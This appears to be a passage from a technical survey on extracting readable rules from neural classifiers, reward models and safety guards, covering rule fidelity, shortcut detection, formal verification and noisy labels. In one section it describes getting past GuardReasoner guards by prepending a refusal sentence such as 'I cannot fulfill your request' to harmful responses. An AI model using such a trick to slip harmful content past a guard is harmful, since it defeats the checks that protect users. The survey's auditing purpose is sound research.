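For a model that outputs a score, such as a reward model, the usual measure is the share of the variation in scores that the description reproduces. *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (2026) reports shares of 81% to 95% for a network that grades writing. Those shares came from a random forest, a collection of decision trees too large to read through, and small weighted sums did worse. Even 5% unexplained variation could matter for a reward model, because a tiny difference in score can decide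 which of two responses ranks higher.

### Rules learned from trained agents

ILP researchers have already learned rules from the behaviour of trained networks, although these networks controlled simulated agents and did not screen text. Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, recorded what two agents observed and did in a warehouse, where they had to find requested shelves and deliver them. The researchers chose the predicates by hand. ILASP, an ILP program that prefers short rules, then learned when each agent takes each action. One of its rules, in the notation used for Golem, is

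`forward :- ego(n), good_shelf(north, D), D <= 1.`

Under one induced rule, the agent moves forward if it is carrying nothing and a requested shelf is at most one cell to the north. Veronese and colleagues call such rules "human-readable and, apparently, meaningful", and this one makes sense.

They measured how well the rules matched the agents with an "activation rate". For an action such as `forward`, this is

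(times the agent moved forward and the rules implied it) / (times the agent moved forward).

The rate for the rules as a whole rose from about 8% early in training to almost 30% at the end. By this measure, even the best rules failed to account for most of what the agents did, and a reader could not have known that from the rules.

The activation rate also does not count false alarms. An unconditional rule to move forward would score 100% for `forward`. The activation rate is therefore only half of a fidelity measure, like counting the positive examples that a Golem clause covers without checking the negatives.

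The rules matched some actions much better than others. The match rate for picking up or putting down a shelf rose a lot during training and stayed fairly high when the team tested the same rules in larger warehouses. The match rates for movement barely changed during training and generally fell in the larger warehouses. Veronese and colleagues suggest that movement is harder to describe because an agent can reach the same position in several ways, for example by turning left three times instead of right once.

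They also found that the learned rules kept changing after the agents' rewards had levelled off. A description of a network may therefore be out of date after more training, even if the network's performance looks the same.

### Rules learned from text classifiers

Rules can match text classifiers much more closely. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *J-Miner*, trained small language models for tasks such as detecting spam, toxic comments and sarcasm, then described each one in four steps:

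1. They translated the classifier's internal activations into words from its own vocabulary, so that a comment might activate "hate" or a text message "cash".
2. They ranked the words by how much more often each was active for one of the classifier's answers than for the other, and kept the top 16.
3. They fitted a rule to the classifier's answers. One version was a weighted sum of the 16 words, and another was a logical rule with at most five conditions.
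4. They measured fidelity on new texts.

Across six yes-or-no tasks, the weighted sums had a mean fidelity of 88.8% and the logical rules about 86%. Their fidelities were 90.5% and 89.5% on toxic comments, and 75.0% and 69.3% on sarcasm.

Fidelity was much lower on the texts the classifiers got wrong, which is where an auditor needs it most. The classifiers mislabeled 281 test texts, and the weighted sums gave the same wrong answer on only 66.2% of them. Guessing would have matched about half. The rules therefore failed to reproduce about 95 of the mistakes, and a reader who studied only the rules could not have predicted those.

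Gao and colleagues also fitted the weights to the correct labels while keeping the same 16 words. Mean fidelity barely changed, at 88.7%, and the rules still reproduced 63.7% of the mistakes. This is encouraging for anyone who studies labels to learn about a network, but the 16 words came from the network's activations and answers, which an auditor with only the labels would not have.

The words in the rules are also easy to misread, because on average only about 10% of activations occurred in a text that contained the word itself. In one toxic comment, "hate" was active at the words "dark" and "shameless". When the team deleted those two words, the classifier changed its answer to non-toxic. Deleting "won" and "best" instead had no such effect. Across the six tasks, deletions chosen with the rule moved the classifier's score in the predicted direction an average of 12 percentage points more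 often than random deletions did. The rules therefore capture something that affects the classifier's output.

In a further experiment, a much smaller network read the text and predicted which of the 16 words would be active, so that the rules could run without the original classifier. Fidelity rose to 93.3%, but the smaller network predicted all 16 words correctly for only 17% of the texts and got an average of four words wrong per text. Fidelity measures only how often the rules match the classifier's answers, so it could rise even though the stated reasons matched the classifier's activations less well.

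One response is to test parts of the network directly. *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation* (2026) uses fitted rules only as suggestions. Its method switches off neurons to find the ones that control a behaviour, then attaches readable rules that predict when those neurons control it.

### From a pattern in the labels to a pattern in the model

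An auditor who suspects one particular pattern doesn't need a description of the whole network. *UNMASK* is the clearest test of the gap between labels and models, because it finds patterns in training labels and then checks whether two trained networks, BERT and RoBERTa, rely on them. In its main task, a classifier reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The procedure has five steps:

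1. A language model reads batches of training examples without their labels and suggests superficial patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false. For this task it suggested 625.
2. A second language model checks the code, and the system repairs faulty tests and merges duplicates. This left 172 patterns.
3. The system runs each test on 5,000 examples. It keeps a pattern only if the pattern is associated with a label in one part of the data and again in a separate part, then selects the ten best.
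4. It looks at examples where the pattern is present but points to the wrong answer, and checks whether the network gives that wrong answer unusually often.
5. A language model edits examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct answer. The network counts as relying on the pattern if its probability for the associated answer falls by more than three percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant.

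The odds ratio measures the strength of a pattern in the labels. It is the odds of the associated answer when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent. If three out of four examples with a pattern are contradictions, the odds of a contradiction are 3. If one out of three examples without the pattern is a contradiction, the odds are 0.5, so the odds ratio is 3 / 0.5 = 6.

BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. The results were the same in all three training runs of each network. Six of the ten patterns are:

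| Pattern | Associated answer | Odds ratio | BERT relies on it | RoBERTa relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | Implies | 3.49 | Yes | Yes |
| The hypothesis is over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neither | 3.26 | Yes | Yes |
| The hypothesis contains a negative word | Contradicts | 2.86 | Yes | Yes |
| The premise has "there", "is", "are" or "was", and the hypothesis has "no" or "none" | Contradicts | 5.39 | Yes | No |
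| Both have absolute words, but only one has a negative one | Contradicts | 8.05 | Yes | No |
| The premise has "always", "all" or "every", and the hypothesis has "never", "none" or "no" | Contradicts | 10.01 | Not shown | Not shown |

Both networks relied on the pattern with the weakest association in the labels, and the pattern with the strongest was the only one that the team could not confirm in either network. Ranking the ten patterns by the labels alone would therefore have been misleading. All ten passed step 4 for both networks, so only the edits distinguished them.

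BERT may well use the strongest pattern, even though the test result was "no". Removing the pattern lowered BERT's probability by 7.4 points on average, more than removing some of the patterns that BERT did rely on. But the pattern is rare, and the team had only 27 usable edited examples, too few to distinguish that fall from chance.

Golem would have found none of the ten patterns under its default settings, because even the most reliable was right only 83% of the time, so each one covers negative examples. The networks learned to use the patterns anyway, just as reward models can learn a length bias from labels that no strict length rule fits.

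### Toxic comments and film reviews

The UNMASK team repeated the test on online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic, the task closest to a safety guard's. Both networks relied on all ten patterns the system selected. Six were mentions of groups, such as religions, races or sexual orientations. Editing these mentions out lowered BERT's estimated probability that a comment was toxic by 43 to 52 percentage points.

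Those figures overstate the effect of any one pattern, because the edits usually removed several patterns at once. When the team removed them one at a time, BERT's reliance on interjections was no longer significant, but the other nine results held.

To repair the fault, the team also used the patterns to select a balanced set of training comments, then retrained the last layer of each network on them. BERT's accuracy on its worst combination of group and label rose from 59% to 72%, while its overall accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. These results matched earlier work in which people labelled the groups by hand.

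On film reviews, by contrast, BERT relied on none of the patterns the system could test. The system found ten patterns in each of two datasets, mostly lists of words such as "superb" or "terrible", and had enough examples to test five in one dataset and eight in the other. Removing a pattern changed BERT's probabilities by less than one percentage point on average.

The team expected this, because words of praise and blame are what the task is about, not a shortcut. Each edit had to leave the review as positive or negative as before, so other words still conveyed the opinion. It is therefore safer to conclude that BERT did not depend on any one of these lists than that it ignores such words. The team ran this test on only one network with one training run.

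All these results depend on the quality of the edits. A person checked 100 of them and found that 94 had kept the correct label and 98 had removed the pattern. An edit can still change something else about the text, such as its length or tone, and the network may have responded to that.

### Preference data without a reward model

The team also ran the first three steps on RewardBench2, a set of preference comparisons for testing reward models. In the safety part, responses with an apology were much more likely to be preferred, with an odds ratio of 25.5. When the prompt involved personal information and the response contained a refusal phrase, the odds ratio was 161, and the pattern had no exceptions in the held-out data.

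Other parts of the benchmark had different patterns. In mathematics, responses containing the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" tended to be preferred, with an odds ratio of 22.7. In the Focus part, responses of more than 300 words tended to be rejected, with an odds ratio of 6.4. In the part on following precise instructions, none of the 95 suggested patterns survived. Either that part has no superficial patterns, or it has some that the code could not express.

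*UNMASK* describes these as known reward-model biases but did not test a reward model. Its results show that a reward model that favoured apologies would do well on the safety part of the comparisons, but not whether any existing model favours them. Steps 4 and 5 could answer that, since the same kind of edit also works when the output is a score, as the tests with padding and hedging showed.

### Proofs about guards

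The results for BERT and RoBERTa show that neural classifiers can be audited. An edit test produces a result that other people can check, for example that removing negative words from the hypothesis lowered BERT's probability of "contradicts" by about eight percentage points on average. The condition is readable, but the effect is an average over sampled examples, so it doesn't guarantee anything about the next one.

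Formal verification produces a different kind of statement, which holds for every point in a region. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, applied it to three guards that they had trained from BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. In each guard, a language model turns a text into a list of numbers x₁, …, x_d. The last step computes a score

f(x) = σ(w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b)

and flags the text if the score is above a threshold. Here σ is the sigmoid function from the Bradley-Terry formula.

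The team ran 10,000 known harmful texts through each guard and drew a box around the resulting points, so that each xᵢ lies between a lower limit lᵢ and an upper limit uᵢ. Since σ always rises with its input, the lowest score in the box is at one corner, where the weighted sum is

z_min = Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b.

If σ(z_min) is above the threshold, the guard flags every point in the box, including untested ones. Suppose there are only two numbers, x₁ and x₂, with weights 2 and −1, and b is 0. If x₁ lies between 1 and 3 and x₂ between 0 and 1, the lowest sum is 2 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 1, which gives a score of 0.73. With a threshold of 0.5, the guard therefore flags the whole box. If x₂ could be as high as 4, the lowest sum would be −2 and the score 0.12, so the guard would miss part of the box.

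None of the three guards passed. Each had points in its box that it would not flag, and several smaller boxes around clusters of texts did not help. Nobody can turn such a point back into a text, and some points may not correspond to any possible text. But among the 10,000 texts, the team also found real harmful ones that scored below 0.07, far under every threshold. A single box around all the texts must contain these, so it was bound to fail. Simply running the guards on the texts would have revealed these misses and the wording that caused them.

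A successful proof would also have covered less than it seems to. In a test on new harmful texts, only 23% fell inside the single box for the Llama guard. The proof would also have applied only to the guard's last step, not to the language model that turns text into numbers.

The team therefore tried a softer version, which models the harmful points as overlapping bell-shaped clouds and calculates what share of them lies above the threshold. That share was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. The measure ignores false alarms, so a guard that flagged everything would score 100%. Lowering BERT's threshold from 0.48 to 0.13 also raised its score to 100%, but its accuracy on 200 test texts fell from 90% to 70.5% because it flagged many more harmless texts.

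An edit test has a readable condition but covers only sampled inputs, while a proof about a box covers every point in the box but has no readable condition. A complete rule that people can read has such a condition and covers every input. If a classifier consists of the rule `unharmful(R) :- refusal(R)`, a reader knows the condition and knows that it decides every possible response. The reader can therefore work out the classifier's answer for a response that nobody has collected, provided that the test for refusals is reliable.

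Both methods also need someone to choose what to test, and explanations of a network's decisions may not help with that choice. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models that relied on a planted signal, such as a blurred background, and tried three kinds of explanation, including one that marks the parts of an input that influenced the answer. The explanations were ineffective when the user did not already know what the signal was, and the marking methods sometimes indicated reliance on a signal that the model did not use.

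Asking a language model to suggest hundreds of patterns works better, at least for patterns that fit in a line of code. For comparison, the UNMASK team listed the ten single words most strongly associated with toxic comments. All ten were insults, so an auditor who started from that list would not have thought to test mentions of religion or race.

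## How wrong labels and growing data defeat rule induction

By default, Golem treats every label as correct, but real labels are often wrong or disputed, as human checks of WildGuardMix's harm labels showed. A single wrong label can change or block a rule that thousands of correct labels support.

### One wrong label

Golem's rule for reptiles in the ten-animal task required scales and no gills. Suppose someone records the fish a5 as a reptile. The fish and the two real reptiles all have scales, but they no longer agree about gills, so the condition about gills disappears from their rlgg. The only negative example left for reptiles is the mammal a1, which has hair. Golem can therefore return

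`class(A, reptile) :- has_covering(A, scales).`

This rule covers every fish with scales. It covers three positive examples, while the correct rule covers two, and Golem selects the clause with more coverage.

A mislabelled positive does less damage if it has little in common with the correct ones. Any clause that covers both it and a correct positive then tends to cover a negative too, so Golem discards the clause and lists the mislabelled example as a bare fact. *Learning Logic Programs From Noisy Failures* (2022) describes the same effect in ILP generally, where learned programs overfit by including clauses that cover only the noisy examples.

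A mislabelled negative can force a false condition into a rule. Suppose someone records a3, the mammal that lays eggs, as not a mammal. The other three mammals give milk, are warm-blooded, lay no eggs and have no gills. The animal a3 fails only the condition about eggs, so Golem has to keep that condition. All the other negatives lay eggs too, so Golem can delete the condition about milk:

`class(A, mammal) :- eggs(A, f).`

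One wrong label has replaced the correct condition with a wrong one, so the new rule excludes the platypus from the mammals and includes sharks that bear live young.

If no condition separates the mislabelled negative from the correct positives, Golem discards the whole clause. The rules that cover the most cases are the most likely to be discarded this way. If 1% of the true members of a class are randomly mislabelled as negative, a correct rule that covers N members has a 0.99ᴺ chance of covering no mislabelled ones. That chance is 37% for a rule that covers 100 members and 0.7% for one that covers 500.

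### A limit that ignores coverage

Golem's only remedy is its noise setting, which is the number of negatives that each rule may cover. The default is 0. GR-Train, the second safety dataset in which Feng and colleagues counted refusals, shows how badly this works. Its responses to harmful prompts divide as follows:

| | Labelled unharmful | Labelled harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 19,636 | 114 |
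| Compliance | 2,833 | 20,491 |

The rule `unharmful(R) :- refusal(R)` agrees with 99.4% of the labels on refusals, but Golem rejects it when the limit on covered negatives is 0. If `refusal` is the only predicate, every other clause also covers negatives, so Golem outputs all 22,469 unharmful responses as bare facts.

A limit of 114 lets through the refusal rule, but also a rule that covers 115 positives and 114 negatives, which is hardly better than chance. Nicoletti and Monard criticise the setting for this reason and suggest letting users set a percentage instead. For example, a requirement of 99% accuracy would accept the refusal rule and reject the other one.

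A fixed limit on exceptions also stops working when the dataset grows. A pilot study with 1,000 refusals from GR-Train would contain about six exceptions. If a user set the limit at six and then ran Golem on the full dataset, Golem would reject the rule for having too many exceptions.

Golem may not even see the exceptions, because by default it tests clauses on a sample of at most 500 negatives. GR-Train has 20,605 negatives among these responses, so each one has a 2.4% chance of being in the sample. The chance that the sample contains none of the 114 exceptions is about

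(1 − 500/20,605)¹¹⁴ ≈ 0.06.

Golem would usually reject the refusal rule, but it would accept the rule on about one sample in 16. If there were only ten exceptions, 78% of samples would include none of them.

The noise limit and the sample size may also interfere with each other. If Golem compares the limit with the number of negatives a rule covers in the sample, a limit of 114 is very loose. A rule that covered 4,000 of the 20,605 negatives would cover only about 97 of the 500 in an average sample, and would usually pass. A user can raise the sample size to include every negative, but tests will then run more slowly. An auditor should at least count each finished rule's exceptions on the full dataset.

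### Errors or counterexamples?

The 114 exceptions may not be errors. Feng and colleagues do not describe them as errors, and they had already removed examples whose written reasoning contradicted the final label. Some of the 114 could be harmful partial refusals, the counterexamples that WildGuardMix lacks.

How an auditor should use the exceptions depends on the purpose of the rules. The exceptions are valuable in rules meant to replace a guard, because they stop Golem from treating every refusal as safe. But if the auditor wants to see what a neural guard may have learned, applying the exceptions strictly can hide it.

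Feng and colleagues tested two sizes of GuardReasoner, a guard trained on GR-Train, by adding a refusal such as "I cannot fulfill your request" to the start of harmful responses. At least one of three such refusals changed the verdict from harmful to unharmful for 21.7% of the responses with the smaller model and 16.0% with the larger one. With three control sentences that weren't refusals, such as one about the capital of France, the figures were only 5.0% and 5.7%. The guards evidently relied on refusal language despite the 114 exceptions. An auditor who ran Golem with its default settings on GR-Train would probably have found no refusal rule and missed the problem.

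### Scoring rules instead of rejecting them

Later ILP programs weigh a rule's errors against its benefits. Progol, the program that learned the rules about mutations, scores a clause by how much it compresses the data. For a finished clause, the simplest version of the score is

positives covered − negatives covered − number of conditions.

The refusal rule scores 19,636 − 114 − 1 = 19,521. A rule with one condition that covers 115 positives and 114 negatives scores 0. Progol can therefore distinguish the two rules that Golem's noise limit treats alike.

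The minimum description length principle extends this idea to a whole set of rules. MaxSynth, which Céline Hocquette and colleagues published in 2024, looks for the rules that minimise

literals in the rules + negatives covered + positives missed.

On GR-Train, the refusal rule has a penalty of 2 + 114 + 2,833 = 2,949, counting its head as a literal. The penalty for having no rules is 22,469. Yang, Wu and Yue used the program MaxSynth on their deliberately mislabelled shoe and Zendo tasks.

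This way of counting can miss rare but serious safety faults, because it treats them the same as random labelling mistakes. Suppose a rule needs four extra literals to exclude three responses that explain how to make a poison. Adding the literals would remove three errors but make the rule four literals longer, so MaxSynth leaves the rule unchanged.

*Learning Logical Rules using Minimum Message Length* (2025) describes a related method that does three things most earlier ILP programs do not. It lets users state how much noise they expect, corrects for an imbalance between positive and negative examples, and attaches probabilities to its rules.

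Another approach is to give each example its own penalty. FastLAS2, which belongs to the same family as the ILASP system that described the warehouse agents, scores a set of rules by adding the penalties for the examples it gets wrong to a penalty for the rules themselves. An auditor could set a high penalty for labels that an expert has checked and a low one for labels from a language model. The auditor could also set the penalty for a harmful refusal according to how much it matters. On GR-Train, the refusal rule correctly covers 19,636 responses and wrongly covers 114. If each missed positive carries a penalty of 1, the rule stops being worthwhile when the penalty for each harmful refusal exceeds about 172.

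Penalties are easy to set badly. Santi, Dal Palù and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Weather Bulletins via ILP*, used FastLAS2 to explain the symbols that Italian forecasters put on weather maps. They had 70 days of data for nine places, or 630 examples. The rules were about 84% accurate on the training data and 57% accurate on other days. The penalty was 1,000 for each missed example but only 1 or 2 for a typical condition, so adding hundreds of conditions to get one more example right still lowered the total penalty. That probably contributed to the overfitting, although the small dataset would have made it likely anyway.

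### Learning rules by small adjustments

*ANDRE* (Sharifi, Wei and Fallah, 2026) avoids the choice between accepting and rejecting a clause by training rules as if they were a neural network. For every possible condition, it learns the probabilities that the rule requires the condition, requires its opposite, or ignores it. Training adjusts these probabilities a little at a time to reduce the total error, and ANDRE then converts the most probable choices into an ordinary rule. A wrong label pushes the probabilities slightly in the wrong direction but cannot eliminate a rule on its own.

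ANDRE also accepts uncertain facts, which is useful when a language model supplies the predicates. Many similar programs combine a rule's conditions by multiplying their values. Ten conditions with a value of 0.9 each give 0.35, so a long rule looks doubtful even when each condition probably holds. ANDRE instead approximates the smallest value, which here is 0.9. When Sharifi and colleagues replaced this method with multiplication, average accuracy fell from 92% to 76%.

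They then tested how many wrong labels ANDRE could tolerate. They made up three target rules, generated examples and flipped some of the labels at random:

| Target rule | Training examples | Most flipped labels with the rule recovered | Fewest flipped labels with the rule missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clause | 200 | 25% | 30% |
| Two clauses | 500 | 25% | 35% |
| Three clauses | 1,000 | 15% | 20% |

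ANDRE recovered the correct rule in nine of the 14 settings, and DFORL, an earlier program of the same type, recovered it in one. ANDRE is a big improvement on Golem's default settings, under which one wrong label can block a rule. But the examples were synthetic, and the longest target had only three clauses with seven conditions in total.

Random flips are also the easiest kind of labelling error to overcome, because they do not consistently favour any wrong rule. Errors in safety data can be systematic, as they would be if WildGuardMix's labelling prompt made every refusal count as unharmful. None of these methods could detect that error from the labels, because no label would contradict the rule that refusals are unharmful.

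### Rules that are hard for any program to learn

Better scoring does not make every kind of rule practical to learn. In 1993, William Cohen of AT&T Bell Laboratories studied the effect of relaxing Golem's restrictions. In this kind of learning theory, a program learns a class of rules efficiently if it runs in polynomial time and probably finds a nearly correct answer for any rule in the class.

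| Type of clause | Can a program learn it efficiently? |
|---|---|
| Determinate, with a fixed depth and no recursion | Yes |
| Determinate, with a depth that grows as the logarithm of the problem's size | No, unless certain cryptographic systems are breakable |
| Not determinate, with a fixed number of free variables | Only if the same is true of DNF formulas |
| Determinate, with a fixed depth, but recursive | No, unless certain cryptographic systems are breakable |

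The result about depth treats a clause as an electronic circuit. Background facts such as `and(1, 1, 1)` and `or(0, 1, 1)` can describe what each logic gate does. A condition such as `and(X, Y, Z)` then acts as one gate, and its output Z can be an input to the next condition. A clause of depth d can therefore imitate any circuit of depth d. Learning the clause means working out an unknown circuit from its inputs and outputs, and some cryptographic systems are secure only if that is hard.

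A free variable is one that appears in a rule's conditions but not in its head. In the invented rule that a prompt is harmful if it mentions W and W is a weapon, W is a free variable. The rule holds if the first thing mentioned is a weapon, or the second, or the third, so the single variable stands for a long list of alternatives. Cohen proved that clauses with even one free variable can imitate any DNF formula, a set of alternatives that each combine several conditions. Whether a program could learn DNF formulas efficiently was a well-known open problem at the time.

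These results are stronger than Kietz's, which assumed that the learner had to answer with a single clause. Cohen allowed any answer that a computer can evaluate quickly, including a neural network. But his results concern the worst case, so a program can still find the weapon rule, which has only two conditions, by trying every pair of predicates. The recursive case is also unlikely to matter much for safety rules like these, which do not refer to themselves.

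ProGolem, Golem's successor, gives up determinacy and keeps its clauses from growing too long by only deleting conditions. This shifts much of the difficulty to testing the clauses. If a clause refers to three words and a response has 100 different words, there are up to 100³, or a million, combinations to check. For the 20,605 negatives in GR-Train, that makes about 21 billion combinations in the worst case, though a good program can skip most of them.

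### Removing rules before the search

Programs that search through possible rules also face growth in the number of those rules. *Honey, I Shrunk the Hypothesis Space (Through Logical Preprocessing)* (Cropper, Gouveia and Cerna, 2026) gives an example with eight simple predicates about lists and numbers. Even if no rule may use more than four variables or contain more than four literals, the learner has at least 3,183,545 candidates to consider, and the answer could be any combination of them.

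Their program, Shrinker, reads the background facts before learning begins and removes rules that cannot be part of the best answer:

- A rule can never apply if it requires a number to be both odd and even.
- A condition is redundant if another one implies it, as "is odd" implies "is a whole number".
- Two conditions are redundant together if they must give the same value, such as two references to the first item of a list.
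- A condition is useless if it is always true, such as "this list has some length".

In the best case, ten seconds of this preparation cut the learning time from more than ten hours to two seconds.

This could remove something that an auditor wants to see. Suppose that no refusal in a dataset contains dangerous instructions, and the background facts record this with a predicate `no_instructions(R)`. Every refusal then satisfies `no_instructions(R)`, so the condition looks redundant in

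`unharmful(R) :- refusal(R), no_instructions(R).`

Shrinker could discard this rule before the learner used any labels, and leave the shorter rule that treats every refusal as safe. Negative-based reduction does the same later. Both treat something that happens to be true of the collected texts as if it were always true.

Programs also waste time on copies of the same rule. Two Zendo rules may differ only because one calls a piece B and its size C, while the other swaps the letters. Cropper, Cerna and Järvisalo (2025), in *Symmetry Breaking for Inductive Logic Programming*, put the variables in a fixed order and discard many of the copies, while always keeping at least one version of each rule. Finding every copy would be too slow. They tested the method on 449 tasks, and learning time fell significantly on 128 of them and rose on 12. The gain was largest when rules could have many variables.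 On one version of the trains problem, the average time spent generating rules changed as follows:

| Variables allowed in a rule | Without the method | With the method |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 125 seconds | 4 seconds |
| 8 | 1,411 seconds | 7 seconds |
| 9 | stopped after an hour | 17 seconds |

Both methods help when there are many possible rules, but they do not make it faster to test one rule on many examples.

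### How large are safety datasets?

Safety and preference datasets are big by the standards of early ILP. Golem's triazine study used 17,063 positive pairs. GR-Train has 43,074 responses to harmful prompts, and HH-RLHF has about 169,000 preference pairs. BeaverTails, another safety dataset, has more than 330,000 question-answer pairs.

Some newer programs can handle this many examples, but others cannot:

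| Program and data | Training examples | Time |
|---|---|---|
| FastLAS2, weather maps | 504 in each of five runs | about half an hour for all five |
| ANDRE, relations between nations | 36,496 | 1.2 minutes |
| ANDRE, medical terms | 715,609 | 3.5 minutes |

The times are not directly comparable, because ANDRE ran on a powerful graphics card and the tasks were different. ANDRE's examples were also table rows generated from a much smaller set of facts. The medical data, for example, began as 5,598 facts about 135 terms. Even so, the number of examples in a safety dataset is no longer a serious obstacle for a program like ANDRE. It is still a serious obstacle for FastLAS2. Santi and colleagues had to simplify their weather data because many versions of the task needed more than 128 gigabytes of memory.

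Preparing the facts may take longer than learning the rules. Applying 16 predicates to BeaverTails would require more than five million judgements about whether a predicate applies to a text.

Adding predicates also multiplies the possible rules. Sixteen yes-or-no predicates give 2,516 combinations of up to four conditions. The 625 patterns that a language model suggested for UNMASK's main task would give about 6.3 billion. Golem doesn't try all these combinations, but it is still vulnerable to coincidences. Take an irrelevant predicate that is true of half of all texts, at random. The chance that it is true of all p positive examples and none of the n negative ones is

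1 / 2^(p+n).

With five examples of each kind, a predicate that is true or false at random, with equal odds, has a one in 1,024 chance of fitting all ten labels. Among 16 such predicates, the chance that at least one fits is 1.6%. Among 625, it is 46%. Ten more labels reduce that 46% to 0.06%.

With more data, a strict learner like Golem therefore rejects coincidental rules very quickly, but it is also more likely to reject a correct rule because of a wrong label. A learner that tolerates some errors can benefit from the extra data without losing the correct rule.

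### How exceptions lengthen the list

A program that can handle noisy data may still produce output too long to read. If Golem lists each mislabelled positive example as a separate fact, its output grows with the dataset even though the concept stays the same. At an error rate of 2%, 1,000 positive examples would add 20 lines, and 100,000 would add 2,000.

Real exceptions can lengthen it much faster. Suppose a refusal is harmless with two exceptions: when it mentions a weapon and gives steps, and when it names a person and gives an address. A Horn clause cannot contain "unless both of these are true", so Golem needs a separate clause for each way of avoiding both exceptions:

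`unharmful(R) :- refusal(R), weapon(R, no), person(R, no).`

`unharmful(R) :- refusal(R), weapon(R, no), address(R, no).`

`unharmful(R) :- refusal(R), steps(R, no), person(R, no).`

`unharmful(R) :- refusal(R), steps(R, no), address(R, no).`

All four are necessary. For example, a refusal that gives a crisis centre's address and steps for contacting it satisfies only the clause about weapons and people.

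If there are k exceptions with c conditions each, none of them shared, the number of clauses is cᵏ. Ten exceptions with two conditions each need 1,024 clauses, and every clause has 11 conditions. FOLD-R++ can write "refusals are harmless, except in these cases", so it needs one rule and ten exceptions. The user could also reduce Golem's list to a single clause with 11 conditions by giving it a ready-made predicate for each exception, but would have to know the exceptions in advance.

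Programs that penalise length avoid such lists by leaving out exceptions that affect few examples. The remaining rules can still be hard to interpret. Sharifi and colleagues print a rule that predicts, with about 75% accuracy, whether two countries have a certain tie through intergovernmental organisations. Six of its eight conditions are negative, including that there is no economic aid in one direction and that the first country has not lost territory to some third country. A reader can understand every condition and still not know why the combination should predict the tie.

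A short rule can be just as unhelpful. On data about Alzheimer's drugs, ANDRE's most accurate printed rule has a single condition:

`great_ne(A, B) :- not great_ne(B, A).`

In other words, this relation holds from A to B if it does not hold from B to A. The rule is 92% accurate, but it can classify a pair of drugs only if someone already knows the answer for the reversed pair.
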